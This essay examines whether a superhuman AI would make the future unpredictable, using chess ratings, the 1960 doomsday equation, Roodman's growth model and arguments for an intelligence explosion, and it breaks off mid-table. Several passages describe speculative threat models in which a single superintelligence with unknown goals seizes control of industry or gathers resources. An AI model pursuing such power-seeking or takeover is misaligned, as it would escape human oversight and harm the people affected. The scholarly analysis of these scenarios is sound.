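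In his 1993 paper, Vinge makes guesses about the world after the singularity. He separates weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at high speed might never reach a human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He expected such minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and thought they might copy and merge parts of themselves. These are vague predictions, but they are predictions, so he can't have meant that nobody can know anything about that world.

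### The argument in steps

Vinge never set his argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To predict exactly what a mind will choose, a predictor must be at least as good at choosing.
2. Minds far better than any human mind will exist, and their choices will steer events.
3. So humans cannot predict events after that point.

None of these steps depends on acceleration. The same problem would arise with a single superhuman AI that never improved itself, but not with fast progress by ordinary human researchers. Vinge expected both superhuman minds and very rapid progress, but said superhumanity was the essential part. So even if the argument works, it doesn't establish substantive unpredictability, which requires forecasts to get worse because progress feeds on itself.

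Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the first premise to domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for a child to learn the best moves, so a superhuman player couldn't surprise anyone with better ones.

A reader's comment on the same entry raises another problem. In principle, a person could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation, and the prediction would come long after the move. A second computer running the same program could predict the move in time if it had the same information and the program used no random numbers. The premise therefore holds only for people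 who rely on their own judgement and can't run a copy of the machine.

Matching or even exceeding a mind's ability doesn't guarantee that you can predict it. A grandmaster can find better moves than a beginner in almost any position but still can't predict the beginner's next blunder. Superior intelligence is therefore only one of several reasons a mind can be unpredictable.

### Forecasting a game without forecasting the moves

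The conclusion is wrong mainly because people can sometimes predict the results of a mind's choices without predicting the choices themselves. A weak chess player can't predict every move a champion would make, because anyone who could do that could play those moves and be as good as the champion. But the weak player can predict who will win, and very reliably when the gap in strength is large.

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess players use for this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

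E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, which is about 0.91.

| Rating lead | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score per game | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The formula doesn't use any information about openings, tactics or positions, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can use it. It predicts the result of a match more reliably than the result of a single game. If there are no draws and the games are independent, a player rated 400 points lower has only about one chance in a thousand of winning at least five games out of ten.

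However, ratings come from past results, and the forecast is confident only if the gap is large. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the score of the 1997 match as 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue. The formula would predict that score for a lead of about 58 points. IBM's programmers knew that their machine would try to win, but they couldn't be sure from its intelligence that it would succeed.

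Yudkowsky gives the fullest explanation of why such forecasts are possible. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability he assigns to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

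Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which people become less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about the outcome as the program gets smarter. In the entry's thought experiment, you write down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. If you gave each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays each of them 5% of the time.

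Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a decent chance against RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, and you can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, it has compared that move with all the others and rated it best. It has probably found something you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner.

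Identical forecasts of every move can go with different forecasts of the result only because computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, you could trace every line of play to its end, and your beliefs about the moves would determine your beliefs about the result. People can't do this, so they have to rely on the separate, more abstract knowledge that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to wins.

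Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts the destination. To do this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He says the same about chess, where he can predict Kasparov's result "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals".

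### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the first premise into a formal claim. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

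The argument works if the prediction has to cover every decision and the person has no help. Its conclusion then follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, as the comparison with chess suggests. The argument doesn't cover a person who reads the answers off a copy of the system, because copying the system's answers doesn't make the person as smart as the system. It also doesn't rule out predicting some of the decisions. When a chess position leaves only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict what Deep Blue will play.

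Yampolskiy accepts several of these limits. He writes that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that beat random guessing, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. He compares this to physics, where people predict ordinary processes without following each atom. The proof doesn't estimate how large forecast errors will be. He suggests that surprise should grow in proportion to the intelligence gap between predictor and system, but he offers this as a simple heuristic and doesn't test it.

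He also cites results from computer science that seem to support the same conclusion. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some specified way. But the theorem applies to programs regardless of how intelligent they are, and people can still prove things about particular programs, and often do. Yampolskiy also cites evidence against the conclusion. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are simple grids of cells that follow fixed rules, including some whose exact behaviour nobody can work out without running every step. They found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems by ignoring the small-scale detail.

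His strongest conclusion is that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof alone doesn't support this, because a person can sometimes be sure that a system won't do something without being able to predict what it will do. If the software that runs a chess match rejects illegal moves, no engine can move a rook diagonally, however brilliant it is. To reach his conclusion, he would also have to show that no such restriction could cover every kind of harm. That is plausible in the real world, where nobody has a list of all harmful actions, but the proof doesn't show it.

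### What would still limit a superhuman mind

Most contributors to the debate that Hanson ran in 1998 thought Vinge overstated how unpredictable smarter minds would make the future. Their firmest examples came from physics. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that people can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, though he accepted that such predictions might be much less reliable than before. He considered an event predictable to the extent that people can reasonably give some outcomes higher probabilities than others, and physical law already rules some out. For example, a superhuman AI almost certainly couldn't send a signal faster than light.

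People can discover such limits long before anyone builds the technology. In 1982 physicists used facts available since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. But these limits leave an enormous range of possible futures. Nielsen admitted he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people want forecasts of.

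Chaos also limits what any mind can predict. The research group AI Impacts calculated, for example, that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. By the same arithmetic, someone who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more finely adds only eight or nine bounces. A superhuman mind would predict pinball better than a human, but neither could plan a shot twenty bounces ahead.

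This helps human forecasters only indirectly. It rules out plans that depend on predicting chaotic events far in advance, but it doesn't show which of the remaining plans a superhuman mind would choose.

Max More, another of the 1998 contributors, argued that even a very fast thinker would have to run experiments and wait for the results. A medical trial that follows patients for five years, for example, would still take five years. The thinker would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own speed. He expected a surge in progress with no sudden break. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics, where a superintelligence could change things physically without waiting for anyone.

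### A fog or a wall

Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future harder to see, but he expected the view to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has. Tyler similarly argues that there is no single date at which prediction breaks down, because some things become unpredictable within seconds and others stay predictable for billions of years. Superhuman AI might shorten the forecast horizon for share prices to minutes without changing the horizon for eclipses.

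The critics are right that Vinge's argument doesn't imply that every quantity would become unpredictable at once. But for quantities that depend closely on what the new minds decide, how far ahead people can predict could still shrink abruptly. If one system far beyond human ability took control of most industry, next year's steel output would depend on its plans, and decades of data on steel might suddenly be of little use. Predictability is more likely to decline gradually if AI systems gain ability and influence gradually, which the critics assumed as much as they argued for.

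Hanson also rejected the idea that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish can't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have language and general reasoning, and groups of people manage systems that no single member understands. He saw little reason to think that new ideas about minds would be impossible to explain to us. This is a good reply to Vinge's flatworm comparison, but it concerns understanding more than prediction. A chess commentator, for example, can often explain a champion's move that they couldn't have predicted.

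In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that people could predict some of what superhuman minds do, even if the gap were as wide as the one between humans and insects, because ants can predict some human behaviour. He had in mind simple conclusions like those Hanson drew from principles of selection and evolution.

Economics might supply more detailed forecasts. Bostrom wrote that if many independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For instance, if a hundred of them sold computing power to the same customers, competition would push the price down towards the cost of supplying it. A forecaster could predict this without understanding any of the sellers' inventions. But such forecasts depend on there being several sellers. Bostrom suspected that there might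 be only one superintelligence, and a single dominant system might have no reason to sell anything.

### When nobody knows the goal

The chess example assumes that both players want to win. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases, people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in an abstract form such as "make the world better". This is the best reply to the critics, because their prediction of the chess result depends on knowing the players' goal.

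Suppose a player with a 400-point rating lead is equally likely to be trying to win or secretly trying to lose. The player's expected score is 0.91 when trying to win and close to zero when trying to lose, since losing on purpose is easy. The average is about 0.45, which is hardly better than a prediction made knowing nothing about either player. The rating is still accurate, but it measures how well the player does when trying to win.

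An unknown goal matters more when the player is stronger. A weak player who wants something strange usually won't get it, so the game turns out much the same whatever the player wants. A very strong player will get it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on a goal the forecaster doesn't know. The second half of Vingean uncertainty, the growing confidence about outcomes, therefore applies only when people know the goal. If they don't, greater capability can make both a system's actions and their results harder to predict.

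Some predictions are still possible even then. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If it contained superconducting cables, an engineer could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently. Many different goals require energy and materials, so a forecaster may be surer of a system's intermediate steps than of its final aim. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. Bostrom himself made a prediction of this kind in 1998, when he confidently expected a superintelligence to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. But forecasters can't tell from such a prediction what a system will do with the resources it gathers, which matters a good deal to the people living nearby.

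A forecaster can also try to infer a system's goal from its past actions. If those actions have all led to a similar result, the system may want that result, and Arbital suggests predicting that its future actions will lead there too. This requires a record of past behaviour, as a chess rating does. It also assumes that the system will want the same things when it has far more power and many more options, and the record can't show whether it will.

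Bostrom thought forecasters could learn about the future by studying the people who build the first superintelligence. Those people may be able to choose its values. Its advanced technology would then let it reshape the world to fit them, so a short list of the values that influential people hold might give a short list of likely futures. He noted that if the builders make a serious mistake, the system will have values that nobody intended. Even without a mistake, he added, it might be hard to calculate what the chosen values imply. For example, a forecaster who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to work out what arrangement of matter produces the most of it.

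## The 1960 equation that gave infinite population in November 2026

Vinge used "singularity" for a place where the rules change, and said that nothing there had to become infinite. An older forecast did contain an infinity. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an equation in *Science* that gave an infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

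### How the equation worked

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, and their numbers level off along an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. In their view, more people make a more effective team against nature, which improves living conditions and makes the population grow even faster.

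They wrote this feedback as

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people, t is the time in years, and a and k are constants. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to N^(1/k). If k is close to 1, a population twice as large grows about twice as fast in percentage terms, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Solving the equation gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ − t is the number of years left until the date t₀. As that number shrinks to zero, the population goes to infinity. The three authors called t₀ "doomsday".

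They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that gave the smallest squared errors:

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until November 2026 gives a rough population figure.

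The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but with an error of five and a half years either way, doomsday could have come at any time from 2021 to 2032. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies populations, explained to Newsweek that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

Von Foerster did not expect the infinity either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* said so when the paper came out. Luis Rocha, who later discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha says von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. Calling the date a failed forecast is therefore a little unfair. But the curve was a serious fit to data, and it makes a definite prediction for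 every year before doomsday.

### The curve against the real population

| Year | Years left | Curve (billions) | Real population (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

The real figures are rounded United Nations estimates. For more than thirty years after the paper appeared, the population was slightly larger than the equation predicted. Umpleby's online bibliography of the equation lists a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that, the curve rose above the actual population. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news!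 The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the equation, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The growth rate showed the problem 14 years before the total did. On the curve, the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, which comes to 2.1% in 1980. The real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). So by 1980 the population was already growing more slowly than the equation required, although the total was still about a tenth above the curve.

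The curve's success between 1960 and 1990 is also less impressive than it looks. Starting with the 3 billion people of 1960 and adding 1.8% a year, roughly the growth rate of the late 1950s, gives 5.1 billion for 1990 and 6.1 billion for 2000. Without assuming that the growth rate rises, this forecast is as good as the hyperbola for 1990 and better for 2000.

The evidence for acceleration comes from earlier centuries. Hart (2026) notes in *News just in* that the population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion and 48 years to reach 4 billion. A forecaster in 1805 who assumed that the last doubling time would continue would have expected at most 1.4 billion people in 1960, less than half the real number. The next doubling, to 8 billion in 2022, also took 48 years. Two equal doubling times fit exponential growth, and growth has slowed further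 since.

### Why the feedback broke

In this feedback loop, more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and better medicine, and more children survive to have ideas of their own. The link from ideas to food and medicine held up well after 1960. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations, and so far it mostly has.

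As people got richer, they had fewer children instead of more, so a larger and more inventive population no longer grew faster. In 1960 there were 32 births a year for every thousand people, and women had five children on average. Hart gives today's figures as 16 births and 2.2 children.

Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." That is true of the equation. The paper itself ends by recommending almost exactly this. Its authors wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children, and they mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families as ways to do it. Families reached those numbers largely by their own decisions. (The philosopher David Thorstad has since used the case against arguments for an intelligence explosion.)

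### What the infinity meant

An accelerating process can be predictable. The three authors calculated that, using the population evidence available in their times, Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years of the paper's date, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. If those calculations are right, one simple rule described steadily accelerating population growth for more than a thousand years, and the forecasts improved as data accumulated.

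The real population could not become infinite, so the equation had to fail before November 2026, but it gave no indication of how long before. It failed three decades early, with fewer than 6 billion people alive, and lack of space was not the reason. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death", but even one day before that date, the equation gives about 62 trillion people, which leaves each of them a little over two square metres of land.

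Data from outside the curve, such as the birth rate, would have given a much better limit on how long the equation could hold. With 32 births a year per thousand people, a population cannot grow faster than 3.2% a year, even if nobody dies. The curve passes 3.2% in about 1996, so a demographer in 1960 could have said that the equation would fail by then unless the birth rate reached a record high or people stopped dying. That was only the latest possible date for the failure, and growth began to slow in 1968.

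The margin of five and a half years measured only how well 24 data points fixed the date if the equation was right. It left out the chance that people would stop behaving as the equation assumed. Even if the equation was right, the margin made the predicted population more uncertain for years closer to doomsday. Moving the date by 5.5 years in either direction, with the other constants unchanged, gives between 4.4 and 5.9 billion people for 1990, but between 15 and 131 billion for 2020.

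This case gives little support to substantive unpredictability. The forecasts became very bad because the feedback weakened, and the world changed more slowly and less dramatically than the curve implied. Feedback would have to strengthen for the future to outrun forecasters.

### Roodman's model of the world economy

Sixty years later David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, revisited the problem with better statistics. He modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than population, because he thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His main data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

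In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman describes his model informally as

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

Here Y is gross world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ covers steady gains or losses from other causes. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above zero, a larger economy tends to grow faster, and the curve can reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so doubling the economy raises the part of the growth rate that depends on its size by about 46%. The equivalent of B in the 1960 equation is 1/k, or about 1.

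Because of the random shocks, the model gives a range of dates instead of a single one. A computer simulates history in small steps and draws a new shock at each step. Good luck in an early century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster, so the luck compounds. In Roodman's simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, as might happen if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. He then ran 10,000 simulations starting from the real economy of 2019, each with slightly different constants to allow for uncertainty in the fit.

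Starting from 2019, the model's median explosion year is 2047, meaning a 50% chance of explosion before then. Roodman's 95% range of 16 years either way describes uncertainty about the median, and single histories can explode outside it. The chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable.

The date depends a good deal on the data:

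| Data that Roodman used | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| World product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| World product from 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| World product from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| An older set of estimates, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

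The fourth row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use the model as a forecast. The model put the explosion 31 years away when fitted to data up to 2000, and still 28 years away when fitted to data up to 2019. Von Foerster's imaginary monarchs had converged on a date as evidence accumulated, but 19 more years of data moved Roodman's date 16 years later.

Roodman also tested the model against history and reported where it failed. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and used it to predict the economy of 1820. The actual economy was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the model underestimated the growth brought by the industrial revolution. The next two data points were also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990 the economy has repeatedly fallen below the model's predictions. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random, so a run of high values followed by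 a run of low ones suggests that it is missing something.

### Reading an infinity in economics

Roodman, who does not believe in infinite output, takes an infinity as a sign that someone has applied a model outside the conditions it suits, where a once negligible factor has become important.

One such factor is the time real inventions take to be adopted. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly. Roodman gives an example in which the economy moves in steps of a generation. It starts with one unit of technology and one unit of each other input, such as labour and machines, and produces one unit of output. Each generation adds its whole output to every input. The inputs first go from 1 to 2, and output rises to 4, because doubling labour and machines doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. The next generation has inputs of 6 and output of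 36, and the one after that has inputs of 42 and output of 1,764. Growth speeds up enormously, but output is still finite after any number of generations.

When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that economic activity used up, the same feedback made output explode and then collapse as the resources ran out. So a forecaster can't use the infinity in the simpler model to predict even whether output will rise or fall. Roodman concludes that the long-run path of the economy is unstable and that the range of plausible futures is wide.

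Standard growth theory avoids the infinity by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman objects that richer societies spend more on research, so this assumption rules out the infinity from the start. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* suggests how super-exponential growth could be possible even though growth has not increased since 1880. If new ideas get harder to find, research needs a growing population just to keep growth constant, and growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people, which it stopped doing in the 1960s. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. One reason to take this seriously is that an economy able to build its researchers could expand research without population growth.

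### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) questioned whether economic history contains one long acceleration. His post, *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, drew long replies from Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Garfinkel's first complaint is about the data. Population figures before 1800 are guesses for most of the world, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Estimates of early world product depend on these population figures, so a precise fit to them can create false confidence.

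Garfinkel also separates the industrial revolution from everything before it. Everyone agrees that growth sped up then, and a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits a series whose growth rate has recently jumped. The harder test is whether growth was already accelerating beforehand. When he fitted population data only up to 1700, his estimate for the exponent on population ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes the 1960 paper's value of about 1 but includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He added that the data were too poor for this result to count for much either.

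Garfinkel finds it at least as plausible that growth changed in a few distinct episodes. Farmers could accumulate draught animals and improved land, which wandering foragers could not. Industrial societies had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. If each way of life had its own typical growth rate, a smooth curve through all of them would describe the past without explaining it, and would be little help in predicting whether another change is coming.

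Christiano replied that the population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by about 13,000, which is far more than anyone believes. So he argued that growth must have sped up sometime between the start of farming and the first factories. But he conceded that the argument depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of growth after the year 0. If the population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much easier to believe.

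Roodman replied that Garfinkel's criticism was partly misdirected, because an exponent of 1 is a special case and any value above zero still leads to infinity. He also complained that people in the debate often said one story fitted history better than another without specifying how large or how random the errors should be, and almost any curve fits if the errors can be anything. But he partly conceded the main point, saying that he found episodes quite plausible and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

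Growth could still explode even if it has come in episodes. In 2000, Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of exponential eras, each much faster than the last. The pattern suggested that the economy might double in days or weeks in the next era. Garfinkel accepted that two past jumps in the growth rate could make a third more likely than not, though less certain than if growth followed a hyperbola. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

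By the end, the two sides disagreed more about the past than about the future. Christiano said that his forecast from history was "maybe, maybe not", and that it would stay the same even if he changed his mind on every disputed point. History was enough to make him reject the assumption that the future will resemble recent decades, but for a more definite forecast he looked at what was happening in technology.

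## Good and Chalmers on the intelligence explosion, and Thorstad's objections

Economic history leaves open whether AI could cause another burst of growth. The best-known philosophical argument that it will doesn't use history at all. I. J. Good gave it in a few sentences in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes them before building a longer version. Good's reasoning goes roughly like this:

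1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

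There is a gap before the last step, because a machine that designs better than people can't necessarily improve on itself. Chalmers fills it. If people designed the machine, it can be no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer can beat that, so the machine can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same. (This assumes that the machine has at least the resources its designers had.)

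But a sequence of machines can keep improving without improving much in total. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% more intelligent, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine is better than its predecessor, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on the size of the improvements.

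### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
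4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", and by defeaters he means disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He expects AI partly because he thinks the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate on other hardware.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He kept these periods loose because earlier writers had been bolder. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in 1996, predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040. Good and Yudkowsky got their dates wrong because it is hard to predict when something will be invented. No self-improving AI existed that could have upset their forecasts.

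If AI++ arrived thirty years after AI+, Chalmers's argument would have succeeded completely, and forecasters would have had thirty years to update their forecasts.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a designer that is 10% more intelligent always produces a machine that is another 10% more intelligent, the improvements don't shrink, and 73 redesigns make the machine about a thousand times as intelligent, though at one redesign a year that would take 73 years.

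Chalmers gets a faster timetable by adding a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AI designers need two years of their own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. Each generation then takes half as long as the last, like the doublings on a hyperbolic curve, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. After ten generations, a day and a half is left, and the machines run about a thousand times faster than at the start but are only 2.6 times as intelligent. The 73rd generation would have to finish its work in the time light takes to travel four thousandths of a millimetre.

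Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version. He argues that speed and intelligence could still far exceed human levels in a fairly short time, since human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that in a loop of separate steps, growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

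### Bostrom's equation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom turned the argument into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Once AI does the designing, a system that is twice as intelligent might supply twice the effort. If it does, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

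Bostrom also considered recalcitrance that falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Each further unit of intelligence then becomes easier to add as the system improves, so intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which makes the growth hyperbolic. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those numbers follow if intelligence had been doubling every 18 months through human effort alone, and the AI starts by contributing as much effort as all the humans combined.

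Bostrom justified the 1/I assumption by appealing to something like Moore's law. Suppose capacity has doubled every 18 months under constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit must have fallen as 1/I.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the effort was far from constant and that computing capacity isn't intelligence. He also considers Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Some describe plausible improvements, such as faster hardware or larger training datasets, but don't show that these would continue for long enough. Others, such as the possibility that a single clever software insight produces superintelligence, seem to him to restate the hope without supporting it.

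### What Thorstad doubts

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that AI's intelligence will grow as the singularity hypothesis claims. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, causing a fundamental break in human history. Fast growth that soon levels off, as population growth did, doesn't meet this definition.

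Thorstad considers the intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim, meaning it starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, the same growth would take twenty years. Bostrom, by contrast, thought the rise to superintelligence would very probably take no more than a few years, and possibly only hours.

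Thorstad is right that a claim of thousandfold growth within days carries a heavy burden of proof. A claim of a few years of unusually fast progress is more plausible to begin with.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, so each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would have the same problem, because the easier discoveries would already have been made.

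His most relevant figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while Moore's law held. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a blog post about the same team's work, describes a similar pattern for soybeans and the whole economy: steady progress despite huge increases in the number of researchers. Trend forecasts worked partly because the growing research effort roughly offset the growing difficulty.

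Thorstad takes the 18-fold fall as evidence that recalcitrance has been rising. But Bloom's team measured the effort needed for each doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit. Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before but added twice as many transistors, so the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

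Suppose the chip researchers had been programs running on the chips. Each doubling would have doubled the number of researchers, while the next doubling needed only 14% more work than the one before. Progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

This is a generous supposition. Chipmakers also needed factories and years of testing, and ideas in AI research may run out faster than ideas in chip design did. Still, the 18-fold fall can't rule out an explosion by itself, because the outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents an economic model in which automation can offset diminishing returns, partly because progress in one field of research helps the others.

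### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Making most of a process faster has little effect if the rest stays slow. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can speed up and the others can't. If all the components take equally long, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to AI research if experiments, chip deliveries or human approvals stay at their old speed:

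| Share of the work that stays at the old speed | 50% | 10% | 1% |
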